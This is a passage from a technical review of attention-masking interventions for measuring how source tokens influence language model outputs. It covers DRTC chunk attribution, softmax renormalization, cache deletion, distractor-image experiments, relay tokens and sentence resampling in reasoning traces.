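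This affects DRTC in particular because it never masks the prompt. When a pivot gets information about the problem from a chunk that restates or has absorbed the prompt, DRTC credits the chunk. In six of Chang's eight case studies, the first chunk of the trace has one of the six largest scores. In one, that chunk reads "Okay, let me try to tackle this problem. So the question is", and Chang attributes its negative score to generic orientation text that steers the model weakly and perhaps noisily. The first chunk, which comes right after the prompt, may instead store information about the problem that later positions use, and masking cannot distinguish these explanations.

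### Where the freed attention goes

Attention weights must sum to one, so when a mask removes the source, the softmax redistributes the source's weight among the remaining positions. The pivot then reads those positions more strongly.

Consider one head with weights a_i and values v_i, whose output is o = Σ_i a_i v_i. When a mask removes key *j*, the other weights keep their proportions and must again sum to one, so each grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − a_j). The new output is

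o′ = (o − a_j v_j) / (1 − a_j)

and subtracting the old output gives

o′ − o = a_j / (1 − a_j) × (o − v_j)

*PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses this formula to decide which key-value cache entries a model can drop to save memory. The formula is exact for one head when the queries, keys and values stay fixed. This condition fails under a mask that covers all layers, because the pivot's state changes after the first layer, which changes its later queries and attention weights.

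Suppose a head has weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three keys with values 1, 0 and 2. Its output is 0.9. Removing the first key rescales the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output becomes 0.8. The formula gives the same change, 0.5/0.5 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.1. If an experimenter instead sets the first key's contribution to zero and leaves the other weights alone, the output falls to 0.4, a change five times as large.

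Zeroing the contribution leaves half the pivot's attention on a value of zero, while masking the key moves that attention to the other keys. Masking a key with a high weight can therefore have almost no measured effect if the key's value is close to the average of the others, and masking a key that contributes nothing can have a large effect. The second key in the example has a value of zero, so zeroing its contribution changes nothing, but masking it raises the output from 0.9 to about 1.29.

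The effects of masking individual keys also do not add up. Masking the first key changes the output by −0.1 and masking the second changes it by about +0.39, but masking both leaves only the third key and raises the output by 1.1. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* when choosing which cache entries to delete. The effect of deleting several entries is not the sum of their separate effects, so they add entries to the deletion list one at a time and recalculate after each addition. For the same reason, the sum of two chunks' DRTC scores does not predict the effect of masking both.

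Renormalization can also make the indirect routes stronger. In the three-token example, P's second-layer weights were 0.2 on A and 0.5 on B. Suppose the remaining 0.3 goes to a marker at the start of the text that holds nothing relevant. The earlier calculation masked A but kept the other weights fixed. With a real softmax, P's weight on B rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the amount of *a* that arrives through B rises from 0.4a to 0.5a. The total amount of *a* in P therefore falls from 0.7a to 0.5a. This drop of 0.2a is smaller than the 0.3a that the direct route carried, because B supplies an extra 0.1a.

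The size of this compensation depends on which positions hold the remaining attention. Many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If a head gives 90% to the first token, 5% to the masked chunk and 5% to everything else, masking the chunk raises the first token's share to 94.7% and the share for everything else to only 5.3%, so little of the freed weight reaches the tokens that relay the source.

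For a mask on a whole chunk, the formula stays the same if a_j stands for the chunk's total weight and v_j for the weighted average of its values. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, carry the calculation one step further, from a head's output to the score of a predicted word. They estimate the drop in the score as

Σ_j a_j (G_j − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ_j a_j)

where the sums run over the masked tokens, G_j is the rate at which the score rises with the weight on token *j*, and Ḡ is the average of these rates over everything the head reads. A token counts as helpful only if attending to it raises the score more than the head's attention does on average. The formula is an approximation for one head, which saves them from running a separate mask for every head and word.

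A larger change in one layer does not necessarily produce a larger change in the final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking the first token with zeroing its value in a model that controls a robot. On average over the queries compared, masking disturbed the attention layers more than zeroing did. For all 15 starting states, however, masking changed the robot's final action less. The later layers evidently processed the two disturbances differently.

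### Are the masked states too unfamiliar?

During training, every position could read all the text before it. A masked pivot can't read the source, but it can still read the tokens after the source, which reflect what the source contained. If this combination was rare or absent in training, the model's response may be due to the unfamiliar situation rather than the role the source normally plays.

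*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions push a model's internal states outside the range it produces naturally. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In other cases the unusual state activates "hidden pathways", and the model produces the expected behavior through a mechanism it does not ordinarily use. There is no general method for telling the two cases apart. Part of the difficulty, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), is that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so there is nothing to check a detection method against.

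When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token of a Mamba-1 model from reading itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer jumped to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They left the cause for later work. Taken literally, the result would mean that the last token's own content normally suppresses an answer the model would otherwise give with near certainty, which seems unlikely. Mamba has no softmax, so the result may not carry over to transformers, but it shows that reading a knockout literally can be misleading.

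The pivot-only mask is milder than many other interventions, however. The pivot still reads only keys and values that the model computed from the actual text. Because the remaining weights still sum to one, each head's output is still an average of those values, and the head could have produced nearly the same output by giving the source little attention. Zeroing a contribution or replacing a state with an arbitrary vector lacks this property. In DRTC, the mask also covers only a small part of the trace. In the larger of Chang's two experiments, a 16-token chunk was about 0.6% of the median trace length of 2,694 tokens.

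Work on cache compression suggests that models tolerate much larger gaps. Hwang and colleagues had a model process a long document, deleted part of its cache, and then had it answer. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 48.9 with the full cache, 47.9 with half the entries deleted, 47.4 with three quarters deleted, and 41.6 with 90% deleted. Go and Park kept 95.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same benchmark with 1.5% of the cache.

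Gaps alone therefore do not make a model malfunction, at least until they become very large. But both methods delete entries that the model can do without, while a masking experiment also removes entries that matter. An average benchmark score can also hide changes in individual predictions. Compression may work so well partly because the model computed the surviving entries while the deleted text was still visible, so they may already contain much of its information. If so, these results are also evidence of how much the indirect routes can preserve.

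Experimenters can also design the mask to keep the model close to its normal operating conditions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks attention to everything except the first token and the current one. It leaves the first token readable to keep the model working in "a relatively reasonable domain". DRTC has the same safeguard by default because the prompt, including the first token, always stays readable.

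Comparing different masks also helps check whether an effect comes from the gap itself. If any gap of 16 tokens disturbed the pivot equally, masking a random passage would have the same effect as masking a chosen one. Any difference between the two must have another cause, though it may be as simple as distance from the pivot.

### What DRTC found

Chang tested four small reasoning models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, on 24 mathematics problems. The most influential 5% of chunks accounted for 23–28% of the total influence, regardless of sign, with about three quarters spread over the rest of the trace.

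The high-scoring chunks often look sensible. For a problem about a polynomial with rational coefficients and many irrational roots, the top chunk in one model's trace is where the model states that such roots must come with partners, which is the central idea of the solution. In another trace, the model had to write a base-16 number in base 2, and the chunk where it briefly misread the question as being about base 6 has a strongly negative score.

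For the main check, Chang masked a span of text that the method had associated with each pivot, and then a random span of the same length. The chosen spans had a larger median effect in all four models, by 0.039 to 0.178, but the random spans still had 84–96% as much effect. The difference was smallest for Ministral-3B, where the median effect was 1.065 for the chosen spans and 1.026 for the random ones, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. It was clearer in a run of 500 problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the median gap was 0.409 (95% interval 0.354 to 0.453) and the gap was positive in 355 problems.

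This check has two limits. It used the same pivots in both conditions, so it tests the choice of spans but not whether the chosen pivots are more sensitive than ordinary positions. Also, the random spans matched the chosen ones in length but not in distance from the pivot, and chunks next to a pivot had two to three times as much influence as chunks at least five chunks away. If the chosen spans were usually closer, that alone could produce part of the gap.

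One would also expect a measure of direct effects to favor nearby text, since only indirect routes become more numerous with distance. A chunk early in the trace may shape everything that follows and still get a low score, because its information reaches the pivots through later text.

The ranking of chunks is much more sensitive to some settings than to others. Weighting all pivots equally barely changes it, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. (A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.) When Chang masked only subsets of the attention heads, agreement with the full mask ranged from 0.22 to 1.00, so masking only some heads can give a very different result. Using four pivots instead of eight gave a median correlation of only 0.34 with the original ranking, and using twelve gave 0.73.

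Chang then compared DRTC with other ways of scoring the same chunks:

| Method | Median rank correlation with DRTC |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.53 |
| Smooth masking | 0.45 |
| Occlusion | 0.30 |
| Activation patching | 0.04 |

Occlusion removes or replaces a chunk in the input and runs the model again. All later tokens then lose access to the chunk, including those that would have relayed it, so occlusion also covers indirect routes. Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another run and lets the change spread, which can also include indirect routes. The low figures of 0.30 and 0.04 could reflect the difference between direct and total effects, but that interpretation may be wrong.

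The pattern in the table does not quite fit that reading. Gradient × input multiplies a chunk's input vectors by the rate at which the output changes with them. An ordinary gradient covers effects through every route in the network, direct and indirect, yet gradient × input agrees with DRTC best, so something besides the choice of routes must affect the figures.

The correlation of 0.30 could have several causes. Occlusion changes the words that the model reads, while the mask hides them and redistributes the attention. The DRTC score combines effects at eight pivots, rescales them and keeps only the part along one direction, and any of these steps can make it disagree with another method. Chang gives little detail about how the patching worked, and patching results can depend strongly on the layer and position patched. Even DRTC with four pivots agrees with the eight-pivot version only about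 as well as occlusion does. The correlation is therefore compatible with a large gap between direct and total effects, but it does not measure one.

Another of Chang's experiments comes closer to connecting the scores with total effects. Chang partly blurred the input vectors of a chunk, which changes what every later token can read, and measured the probability of the correct answer with the text held fixed. Blurring chunks with high DRTC scores lowered this probability more than blurring control chunks from similar positions. The median difference in log-probability was 0.34, and the high-scoring chunks had the larger effect in 74% of cases. This suggests that the ranking carries some information about influence by all routes. However, the figures come from the best of several settings and a subset of examples with stable predictions, and the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.19.

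To isolate how much the indirect routes contribute, an experimenter would have to keep the model, chunk, pivot and outcome measure the same and change only which positions can read the chunk.

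## How much influence survives when the direct path is cut

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, ran almost exactly this experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Such a model turns each image into tokens, up to 1,280 in this study, and places them before the written question. The question tokens can attend to the image tokens, and the position that produces the answer can attend to both.

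The sources were irrelevant images, or distractors. The researchers took 9,052 multiple-choice questions that each needed only one image and showed the model up to five distractors alongside it, chosen so that they could not be used to answer the question. With five distractors, the model's average accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.4%. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost, so the distractors did more than make the model use the wrong image.

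### Three masks on the same source

The pivot in this experiment is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the letter of its answer. Huynh and colleagues first hid the distractors from the pivot alone (a pivot-only mask), then from all the text after the images (the question, the options, the instructions and the pivot), and finally from every token outside the distractors, including those of the relevant image. This last mask is close to a whole-prefix mask, except that the distractors can still attend to one another.

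They tried each mask on 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly without distractors but incorrectly with five. They also tried each mask on 4,118 questions that the model answered correctly in both cases, to see how much damage it did. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it under every rotation of the options.

| Positions that cannot read the distractors | Repaired, layers 0–8 | Repaired, layers 9–17 | Repaired, layers 18–27 | Repaired, all layers | Damaged, layers 9–17 |
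|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot only | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| All text | 19% | 47% | 7% | 57% | 5% |
| Everything | 34% | 56% | 7% | 76% | 5% |

In layers 9–17, masking the pivot repaired about 70 questions and damaged about 80, so it had little net effect. Masking all the text repaired about 1,090 and damaged about 205. A researcher who had masked only the pivot would have concluded that the distractors hardly affected the answers. Extending that mask to all 28 layers would not have corrected this conclusion, since it still repaired only 3%.

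The attention weights are consistent with this. Averaged over layers, the pivot gave 3.6% of its attention to images when there was one image and 5.1% when there were six. At layer 14, it gave 46% to the question. The question tokens gave 10–15% of their attention to images, and the relevant image's share of that fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five. The question's hidden states could therefore already contain a good deal of information from the distractors by the time the pivot attended to the question.

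The masks are nested, since masking all the text includes masking the pivot, and masking everything includes masking all the text. The 3%, 47% and 56% therefore overlap and cannot be added up as shares of the distractors' influence. Subtracting one from another does not isolate a route either. The 44-point gap between the first two masks is the extra benefit of blocking the rest of the text from attending to the distractors when the pivot is already blocked. Huynh and colleagues did not run the opposite mask, which would block the question from attending to the distractors but not the pivot. The pivot's attention to the distractors might matter more in that case.

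The full mask blocks every path that the text mask blocks, plus others, but it does not repair every question that the text mask repairs. Of the questions that the text mask repaired in layers 9–17, the full mask also repaired 92%. About 13% of all the broken questions recovered only under the full mask, and about 4% recovered only under the text mask, so blocking more paths sometimes prevents a recovery.

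The effects of masking each layer band do not add up either. The text mask repaired 19%, 47% and 7% in the three bands, a total of 73%, but only 57% when it covered every layer. Some questions evidently recover if the mask interrupts the distractors' influence at any one of several depths.

The gap between masking the text and masking everything probably reflects an indirect path, in which the relevant image's tokens, or the markers between images, pick up information from a distractor and the text then attends to them. This gap is widest in the early layers, at 19% against 34%. Huynh and colleagues also tested a mask from earlier work that stops every image from attending to anything before it. In layers 9–17, it repaired 10% of the broken questions and damaged 57% of the others. This mask also keeps the images from attending to the start of the prompt, which may explain some of the damage.

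Even the full mask in all layers left 24% of the broken questions wrong. The distractors' content could no longer reach the answer, but their markers remained and the text was still far along the sequence. Length does have some effect on accuracy. Across the three models in the study, five solid black images lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with 13.3 for five real ones.

These percentages are a coarse measure of influence because they show only how often the answer changed. The pivot's direct reading may shift the logits on many questions without changing which option ranks first.

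### Describing an image that the answer cannot see

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) had already shown in *What's in the Image?* that the text after an image can carry much of the image's content. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and blocked every token of its answer from attending to the image in all layers. The 60 or so tokens of the request could still attend to the image, so anything specific the model wrote about a photograph had to come through them.

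GPT-4 then listed the objects in the new description and in the model's ordinary description. The researchers compared the lists with an F1 score, which is high only if the new description keeps most of the original objects and adds few others. The average score was 0.4. Masks that barely changed the descriptions scored only about 0.8 because GPT-4 did not always match the lists correctly, so about 0.8 is the practical maximum.

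The general scene survived better than the details. For a photograph of a black cat in a bathroom sink, the model mentioned the cat and the sink but omitted the faucet, the mouthwash and the toothpaste. It described a US Marine in uniform and a white cap, holding a phone and a bottle, as a person in dark clothing, sunglasses and a black cap. It said that a pigeon standing on a bagel appeared to be defecating. The score counts only objects, so it did not penalize that invention.

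Kaduri and colleagues also ran the opposite mask, which the distractor experiment did not include. When the answer could read the image but the request could not, the score was zero, and the model replied that it was unable to describe images. Letting the answer read the image directly raised the score from 0.4 to about 0.8 when the request could also read it, but did not help when the request could not. The image tokens could still have held usable information, because the model may need something from the request's hidden states before it treats the image as present.

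The direct path mostly adds detail, and it does so in the middle layers of the network. When the answer tokens could attend to the image only in layers 20–40, the score returned to at least 0.75. The researchers also took 231 details that the model left out under the mask and checked where it attended when it named them in its ordinary descriptions. In the middle layers, attention peaked on or right beside the object in almost 73% of cases.

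A further test measured what the request's tokens retained by asking yes-or-no questions about an image after keeping only part of its context:

| What the model could still read | Average accuracy | Scene | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.8% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| The request's tokens only | 61.0% | 73.5% | 46.7% |
| The most-attended 2% of image tokens only | 62.4% | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Both of these | 77.2% | 80.3% | 70.0% |

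Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The request's tokens contained rough information about the scene but nothing useful about color. However, the model had processed them for a request for a general description, and it might have stored the color there if the request had asked about it.

A token can sit between the source and the answer without relaying information from one to the other. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two vision-language models an image and a text that supported different answers, along with an instruction about which one to follow. Blocking the generated tokens' attention to the image or the text had a negligible effect, while blocking the instruction's attention to them had a large one. Most of that large effect came from the words in the instruction that named the source to follow. Cutting off the words about format, such as a request for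 a one-word answer, changed little, although they were also close to the answer.

### Tasks that need the source again

Whether a model can do without the direct path depends partly on what it has to produce. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted colored objects. When it gave only the final number, blocking attention from the answer to the image caused no measurable loss in accuracy, provided the question had been able to attend to the image. When the model reasoned step by step first, the same mask lowered its accuracy. This loss disappeared when the model received the same instruction to reason but was made to answer immediately, so the instruction itself was not the cause.

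The loss also depended on what the model had already written. In a follow-up task, the model had to count the objects of one color in one part of the image. Masking the image just before the model first wrote another object's color reduced accuracy, but masking the image after the text contained enough colors to determine the count did not. The intermediate tokens here are the model's own words, and they can replace the image once they contain the information needed to answer the question.

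The hidden states behind the words already written, and not only the words themselves, affected how much the model still depended on the image. The researchers replayed the same first 64 tokens of an answer, once with the question tokens able to attend to the image and once without, then hid the image from token 65 onward. When the model had originally written those 64 tokens with full access to the image, hiding it lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% if the question tokens had attended to the image, and from 80% to 66% if they had not. When the model had written them with restricted access, the drops were from 83% to 67% and from 69% to 33%. Because the model wrote the rest of each answer freely, the experiment cannot show which states made the difference.

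Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, compared speech recognition and question answering in four models that process sound. They blocked one of three connections at a time, in windows of five layers: from the audio to the prompt, from the audio to the answer, or from the prompt to the answer. Blocking the connection from audio to answer generally harmed speech recognition most. Blocking either of the other two harmed question answering more. In that task, the connection from audio to prompt mattered mostly in earlier layers and the one from prompt to answer in later layers, as one would expect if the prompt relays information from the audio to the answer.

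A plausible reason is that a transcript needs every word in order, and a short prompt may not have room to store them all. A multiple-choice question about a recording may need only one fact, and the prompt specifies which one to extract. In one model, Step-Audio-R1, however, blocking the answer's attention to the prompt also clearly harmed transcription.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a connection may carry information even when blocking it has little effect, because the remaining attention weights increase to replace the blocked weight, and other components may compensate.

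Conversely, information can be present in the intermediate tokens and have little effect on the answer. When the researchers joined two clips into one recording, the word error rate for transcription rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, but question answering became much worse. Audio-Flamingo-Next identified the genre of single music clips 94% of the time but correctly answered only 35% of questions about joined clips. Yet a linear classifier recovered the genres from the prompt's hidden states with 90% accuracy. The two tests are not equivalent, since the questions also covered the order and location of the clips. Still, the prompt's hidden states contained much of the information the model needed, and the model often failed to use it.

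The dominant route can differ between robot-control models performing the same task. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) stopped the tokens that produce a robot's movements from reading the camera image, across four sets of simulated tasks. The success rate of the π0.5 model fell from 94–100% to 0–4%. OpenVLA's fell from 58–76% to 1–44%, so it could still complete some tasks using image information its prompt tokens had absorbed. When the movement tokens could read the image but not the prompt, OpenVLA's success fell to zero on all four sets, while π0.5 kept nearly all of its success on three.

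### Facts, sentiment and names in text-only models

In text-only models, evidence of relays goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) summarizes their account in three steps. The model first adds related facts to the subject's hidden states. Information about the subject and the relation then moves to the last token. Finally, attention layers extract the answer.

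In "Beats Music is owned by", the last token attends directly to the subject, but the states at the subject tokens already contain far more than the words themselves. The state at "Music" must include information from "Beats", since "Music" alone does not identify the company. If an experimenter blocked the last token's attention to "Beats" alone, the model might still answer correctly using the state at "Music". Treating the full name as the source counts this relay as part of the direct effect.

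Geva and colleagues acknowledged that masking attention in only some layers doesn't block information that passed between the positions in earlier layers, which they called "information leakage". The method still works for their purpose, which was to find connections that remain critical despite this leakage.

Later work found the same movement of information in other settings, with some differences between models. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), blocking the last token from attending to the subject and the relation caused large drops in layers 10–20, for prompts in English and in other languages. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs to recall at the subject's last token. Since only attention moves information between positions, relays inside the subject may be more important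 in those models than Geva and colleagues' account suggests.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges et al., 2023) examined how models track whether a text is positive or negative, and found that commas and periods collect and relay the sentiment of the phrases before them. Punctuation has almost no meaning of its own, yet in many cases it was as important to the model's prediction as the phrases themselves, and sometimes more important. Tigges and colleagues called this a partial bottleneck because some of the information still bypassed the punctuation. They suggested that such summaries may matter more as texts get longer, though they described their evidence as a first step. The rows of dots that Brauer and colleagues studied in 2026 are a more extreme case of the same thing.

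The direct path can also carry most of an effect. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies Laya, a model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. Laya places a marker token before every option and computes the option's score at that marker. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one version of the model followed the correct name 67% of the time. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in four of the 28 layers cut this to 16%, while accuracy on the unswapped options stayed at 90%.

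Laya has no causal mask, so every token in an option could have picked up the name and passed it to the marker. These indirect routes were never blocked, yet they evidently carried little of the effect. The result comes from one architecture and from questions that a language model wrote, but it shows that having many indirect routes doesn't guarantee that they carry most of the effect.

Blocking attention also separates whether information is present from whether the model uses it. A linear classifier could identify an option's name from the marker's hidden state at the first layer, but the reading that affected the choice happened around layers 14–17. Blocking it there removed most of the effect.

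### Does one strong route explain the effect better?

The RIFT score of Jin and colleagues, which ranks tokens by their single best route to the answer, outperformed scores that add up all routes. This seems to be evidence against relays through other tokens, because the best route from the token that held the answer was nearly always a single jump.

The score treats the network as an electrical circuit. A connection with attention weight *a* between two different positions has a resistance of 2/*a*. Staying at the same position for one layer adds a resistance between 1 and 2. The resistance of a route is the sum of the resistances at each layer, and a token's score is one divided by the lowest resistance of any route from that token to the answer.

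In the two-layer example from the first section, a source reaches the pivot either directly or through one intermediate token. Assume that staying in place has a resistance of 2. If the direct weight is 0.01 and the indirect weights are 0.8 and 0.9, the direct route has a resistance of 200 + 2 = 202 and the indirect route 2.5 + 2.2 = 4.7, so RIFT selects the indirect route. If the direct weight is 0.4 and both indirect weights are 0.1, the resistances are 5 + 2 = 7 and 20 + 20 = 40, so RIFT selects the direct route. The method can therefore find an indirect route when the links in that route are strong.

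It is biased toward single hops, however. A hop always adds at least 2 to the resistance and staying in place never adds more than 2, so each additional hop tends to raise the total. Jin and colleagues also averaged the attention weights over all heads in a layer. If one head out of 16 gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it none, the average is about 0.056 and the hop adds about 36. A relay that depends on one such specialized head in each of two layers adds about 36 for each hop, even if both heads pass the information on almost perfectly.

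The score had to predict total effects. When the researchers replaced a token in the prompt, every later token could respond to the change, so the measured effect included relays as well as direct reads. They tried two replacements for each token because a single one gives a noisy result. The effects of the two replacements correlated with each other at 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was not far below that, at 0.48 to 0.63.

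RIFT ranked the answer word first among 12 candidates for 115 of 128 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Attention flow, token distance and attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers together, each did so for at most 13 of the 64 questions for either model. None of these three scores had an average correlation above 0.37 with the measured effects in any of the nine datasets.

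Much of RIFT's success came from telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. On the artificial lookup tasks, a simple indicator of which tokens belonged to the relevant records would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT did better than the corresponding indicator, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.67 against 0.61 and 0.60.

RIFT's results are consistent with the knockouts because the two kinds of study measure different things. A knockout measures how much the output changes when a route is blocked. RIFT's results show that the strength of one route is a good guide to which tokens have the largest total effects. A token could rank first because of its strong direct link and still send half its influence through relays, so even a correct ranking would not reveal how the influence was divided.

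The poor results of the all-route scores are also weaker evidence against indirect influence than they may appear. The scores ignore what each head copies and whether later layers use it, so thousands of irrelevant routes can outweigh a few relays that carry a lot of influence.

The tasks also differ. The single-jump finding applies to the letter or word that the pivot had to copy, and other words in the same record may work differently. If a prompt contains "river: M" and asks for the river's letter, the pivot can copy M in one jump, but the model must first connect that M with the river. The position of M probably attends to "river" and stores the connection, in which case "river" would influence the answer through an intermediate token. The distractor images differ even more from the copying case because the answer letter was not written in them. They changed the answer mainly by changing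 the hidden states of the question.

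## Estimating the total effect: later positions and later text

In the distractor experiment, hiding the irrelevant images from all the text corrected far more answers than hiding them from the answer position alone. Measuring a source's total effect requires going further and letting everything that depends on the source change, including the words the model writes next. Several interventions fall between blocking the answer position alone and measuring the total effect, and they differ in what they hold fixed.

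### Removing the source from the cache

Cache removal deletes the source's keys and values partway through the text. Tokens already processed keep their hidden states, including any information from the source. Tokens after the deletion cannot attend to the source, so their hidden states can differ from what they would have been without the deletion.

The effect this measures depends on when the deletion happens. In the earlier four-token example, the source A contributes 0.3a to the pivot P directly, 0.4a through B, and 0.2a through C, which does not read B. We ignore the redistribution of attention. Deleting A after the model processes B but before it processes C removes the direct 0.3a and the 0.2a through C, but not the 0.4a through B, because B has already read A. Deleting A just before the model processes P removes only the direct 0.3a, as a pivot-only mask does. Deleting A before the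 model processes B removes all 0.9a.

Hwang and colleagues, who wanted to save memory, considered how a deletion affects the whole continuation and not just the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a continuation of τ tokens, it splits into two parts:

D(P_t^τ ‖ Q_t^τ) = D(p_t ‖ q_t) + E[D(P_{t+1}^{τ−1} ‖ Q_{t+1}^{τ−1})]

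P and Q are the distributions over continuations with the full and reduced caches, and p and q are the corresponding distributions over the next token. The last term averages over the next tokens that the model would write with the full cache.

When the software chooses which cache entries to delete, only the effect on the next token is available, because later effects depend on text that does not exist yet. To see whether the next-token effect predicts later ones, Hwang and colleagues deleted various sets of entries from the cache of LLaMA3.1-8B and measured the divergence at later positions along one fixed continuation. Deletions with a larger estimated effect on the next token tended to have larger later effects, and this relationship was clearer than for attention-based scores. Their estimate treats the responses of later layers as error, so it allows even less of the model to respond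 than a pivot-only mask does.

### Hiding the source from every later token

A whole-prefix mask leaves the written text unchanged, but with the mask in place, the model recomputes all the hidden states after the source. This removes the direct routes and every indirect route through the hidden states of intermediate tokens.

Deleting the source from the text and recomputing the later states has almost the same result as masking the source at later positions. In both cases, the softmax distributes each later token's attention over the same remaining tokens, and the causal mask prevents any effect on the text before the source. But masking later positions doesn't change the prediction of the first token after the source, because the model makes that prediction at the source's last position. Deleting a 20-token sentence also moves all the later text 20 positions closer to the text before it,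 which can change attention in models that encode distance.

In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz chose to delete sentences because deletion was simpler to implement. They studied how R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, reaches verdicts in invented criminal cases, and compared its predictions for the same written reasoning with and without a given sentence. Most sentences depended most strongly on the one just before them. Some effects reached much further, such as one from sentence 3 to sentence 19 in a drugs case, but those two sentences share several phrases, so the effect may come from the model copying words rather than from a step in its reasoning.

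An experimenter can also replace the source with other text of the same length, which keeps the positions unchanged. The result compares the effects of two particular sources, and later tokens can attend to the replacement. If the later text stays fixed, it may contradict the replacement. For example, changing the ticket price from £12 to £15 could produce "Each ticket costs £15. Three tickets cost £36", and the model may respond to the error as well as to the new price.

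The widest intervention is resampling, in which the model writes new text from the point of the change onward and only the text before the source stays fixed.

| Intervention | Pivot's own reading of the source | Hidden states of intermediate tokens | Words written in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot-only mask | Cut | Not cut | Not cut |
| Removal from the cache | Cut | Cut only for tokens after the removal | Not cut for words written before the removal |
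| Whole-prefix mask | Cut | Cut | Not cut |
| Deletion with fixed text | Cut | Cut | Not cut |
| Replacement with fixed text | Carries the replacement | Carry the replacement | Not cut |
| Resampling without the source | Cut | Cut | Cut |

### Why written words are a second channel

When a model generates text, the source can affect which words it writes, and those words can then affect the answer. Within one pass over the text, hidden states can relay information only to later layers, so no layer can further process information that first appears at the top. But a word the model writes enters the first layer at the next position, where every layer can process it. A single word carries much less information than a hidden state with thousands of numbers, but the model can write thousands of words.

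Let Y(s, w) be the probability of an answer, where *s* is 1 if later tokens can read the source and 0 if they cannot, and *w* is the text between the source and the answer. W(1) is the text the model writes with the source present, and W(0) is what it writes without it. The total effect is

Y(1, W(1)) − Y(0, W(0))

while a whole-prefix mask on the original text measures

Y(1, W(1)) − Y(0, W(1))

It leaves out Y(0, W(1)) − Y(0, W(0)), the effect of the change in wording. Models usually sample words from their predicted probabilities, so each term is an average over many possible texts.

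For example, a model writes "Each ticket costs £12. Three tickets cost £36" and then answers "£36" with a probability of 98%. If a mask stops all later tokens from attending to the source, which is the first sentence, but the second sentence stays in place, the probability might fall only to 95%. If the model has to write the second sentence again without access to the price, the probability might fall to 4%. The mask alone would then measure 3 percentage points of a total effect of 94.

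The fixed-text effect can also be larger than the total effect. If the price appears in the original question, a model that loses the sentence may write it again and answer "£36" 97% of the time. The total effect is then 1 percentage point.

JeaniceK and colleagues encountered this second channel when they deleted facts from a case description. The deletions mainly affected the sentences that restated those facts. Because the text was fixed, the restatements stayed in place and could still supply the facts to later sentences. They noted that finding the inferences the model drew from a fact would probably require masking its restatements too.

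### Masking a sentence and resampling it

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used both fixed-text masking and resampling on the same reasoning traces. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

To measure a sentence's counterfactual importance, they had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the model wrote a new sentence in place of the original. The new sentence often meant the same thing, which reveals little about whether the original mattered, so they kept only the continuations where the meaning differed, judging this by comparing sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). The importance is the KL divergence between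 the distributions of final answers in the first set and in the continuations kept from the second.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first digit starts with a zero in binary. The expected accuracy of the continuations fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model suggested converting the number to decimal first.

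An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion. The older method gives calculations the highest scores, while resampling gives higher scores to plans and expressions of doubt. Once the model has settled on a plan, it will often do the calculation however it words the next few sentences. This pattern may not apply to every task, since JeaniceK and colleagues found that the most important sentences in legal reasoning mostly recalled facts.

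Bogdan and colleagues also measured one sentence's effect on a later one as the change in the probability that the later sentence, or one with a similar meaning, appears. In a problem about printing page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. They describe this as a measure of the total effect, both direct and indirect.

For comparison, they blocked attention to one sentence at a time in all layers and heads, keeping the written trace unchanged. They measured how much the model's predictions changed at every later token and averaged the changes within each sentence. They intended this method, attention suppression, to isolate direct effects between sentences.

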